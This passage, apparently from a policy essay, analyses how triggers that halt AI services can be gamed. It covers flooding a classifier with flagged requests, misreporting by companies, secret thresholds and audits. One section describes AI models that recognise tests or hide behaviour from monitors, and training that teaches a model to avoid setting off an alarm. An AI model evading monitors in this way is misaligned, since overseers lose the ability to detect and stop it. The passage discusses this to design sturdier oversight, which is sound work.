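Who checks the numbers may therefore matter more than which numbers companies choose. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed perplexity in a post on 30 November. It adds that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

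Laws that use computing power as a threshold have a similar weakness, because even a company that isn't trying to evade them will put its effort into work they don't cover. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that these laws largely assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, although companies were already turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* recommends reviewing such thresholds periodically and adding broader tests of what models can do.

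### Outsiders who can start a halt

If a report can start a halt, the person who sends it can cost a company a lot of money with little effort. A rival might win customers during the halt, and a campaigner might get a shutdown they had failed to win by argument. An official could threaten a halt to get a concession on something else.

A report from a rival or a campaigner may still be right. Rivals employ some of the people best able to find a serious flaw, and a campaigner may have looked harder than anyone else. Whoever decides on the halt should therefore ask whether an independent team can reproduce the flaw, and spend little time on the motives of the person who reported it. If the danger seems urgent, a short partial halt can cover the day or two this takes. Fines for mistaken reports would discourage honest people from reporting flaws, so a penalty makes sense only for someone who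 knew the report was false.

Reproducing a flaw protects a company less when the same official judges the evidence and orders the halt. The company then needs written reasons it can take to court.

An automatic trigger can be even easier to abuse than a report. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, its classifier flags 1 percent of them, and a feature stops for everyone when that share reaches 2 percent. Somebody could stop the feature by sending about 10,200 requests that the classifier flags, much as the Shenzhen investors could push a stock to its limit. If the developer counted at most ten flagged requests per account, that person would need over 1,000 accounts. This cap would also make the trigger slower to react to a single determined attacker, but the developer can suspend that attacker's account.

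### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise a test or hide their behaviour from monitors. A trigger that depends on a model's test behaviour or its reports about itself may therefore fail with the models that most need stopping. Under the American bill, hiding something from a monitor would itself count as an incident, but nobody would know to act if the model succeeded.

Developers can reduce this weakness by basing triggers on records the model can't alter, such as which accounts an agent used and which servers it contacted. They should also be careful about training a model until an alarm stops, because the alarm will stop whether the model has given up the bad behaviour or learned to avoid setting it off. A monitor that wasn't used in the training would give better evidence of which happened.

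### Remedies and their costs

Using several triggers makes a halt harder to avoid, but the gain depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose each trigger has a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger because somebody has gamed it, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month. If the triggers are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm in a month |
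|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |

Letting any one of three triggers start a halt makes it hard for a company to avoid one, but it also gives outsiders three ways to force one. Requiring two triggers protects better against outsiders but does much less to stop a company from hiding a danger. A sensible compromise would be to let any one trigger start a mild restriction and require two for a severe one. None of this helps much if all three triggers rely on the same company's logs, because one change to the logs could defeat them all.

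Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to stay just below it or to push a measure just past it. Sifat and Mohamad describe Madhavan's 1992 proposal for periodic auctions, which included a trigger that varies, partly at random, with recent trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. For the AI service above, the developer could draw a new threshold each week between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. An outsider would then need about 15,400 suspicious requests, instead of 10,200, to be sure of stopping the feature. This is a modest improvement, and the cap on how much each account counts would help more.

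Secrecy has larger drawbacks when the company itself is gaming the halt. If only the company knows the threshold, it can change it without anyone noticing, and customers can't tell whether a halt followed the rules. The company could deal with both problems by giving an outside auditor a sealed copy of the threshold in advance and publishing it after any halt. If a regulator instead hid the threshold from the company, the company might stay well clear of it, but could fairly object to being fined for crossing a threshold it didn't know. The general conditions for a halt should still be public.

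Outside audit is the most useful of these remedies, because it makes the others work. For perplexity, an auditor could test every company's models on the same private text, but would still have to adjust for the different ways models divide text into fragments. The auditor would also need to see how a company had trained its models, to tell whether it had made the score worse on purpose. The company would then have to trust outsiders with valuable secrets. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The American bill requires an audit only after a halt, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could investigate and demand documents at other times.

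How well penalties deter misreporting also depends on audits. In the earlier example, a company facing a possible $120 million fine would report only if it put the chance of discovery above 42 percent. Doubling the fine would lower that threshold to 21 percent. But heavy fines can also lead a company to keep fewer records and ask fewer questions, so a regulator would do well to penalise missing records as severely as false ones.

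Reopening a service should take stronger evidence than halting it. If a feature is halted when 2 percent of requests are flagged and restored at 1.9 percent, a company can get it back by slightly changing how it counts. A rule that required the share to stay at or below 1 percent for a full week would be harder to game this way. But the share will fall simply because nobody can use the halted feature, so the developer would have to restore it to a small group first and measure the share there.

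A stricter test for reopening makes halts longer, which gives companies more reason to hide problems and rivals more reason to set off false alarms. If the expected halt in the example lasted 20 days instead of ten, the company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 83 percent, and a rival's false alarm would do twice as much damage. A regulator can limit these incentives by requiring strong evidence but keeping the test quick, with an independent tester ready to start as soon as the company says it has made the repair.
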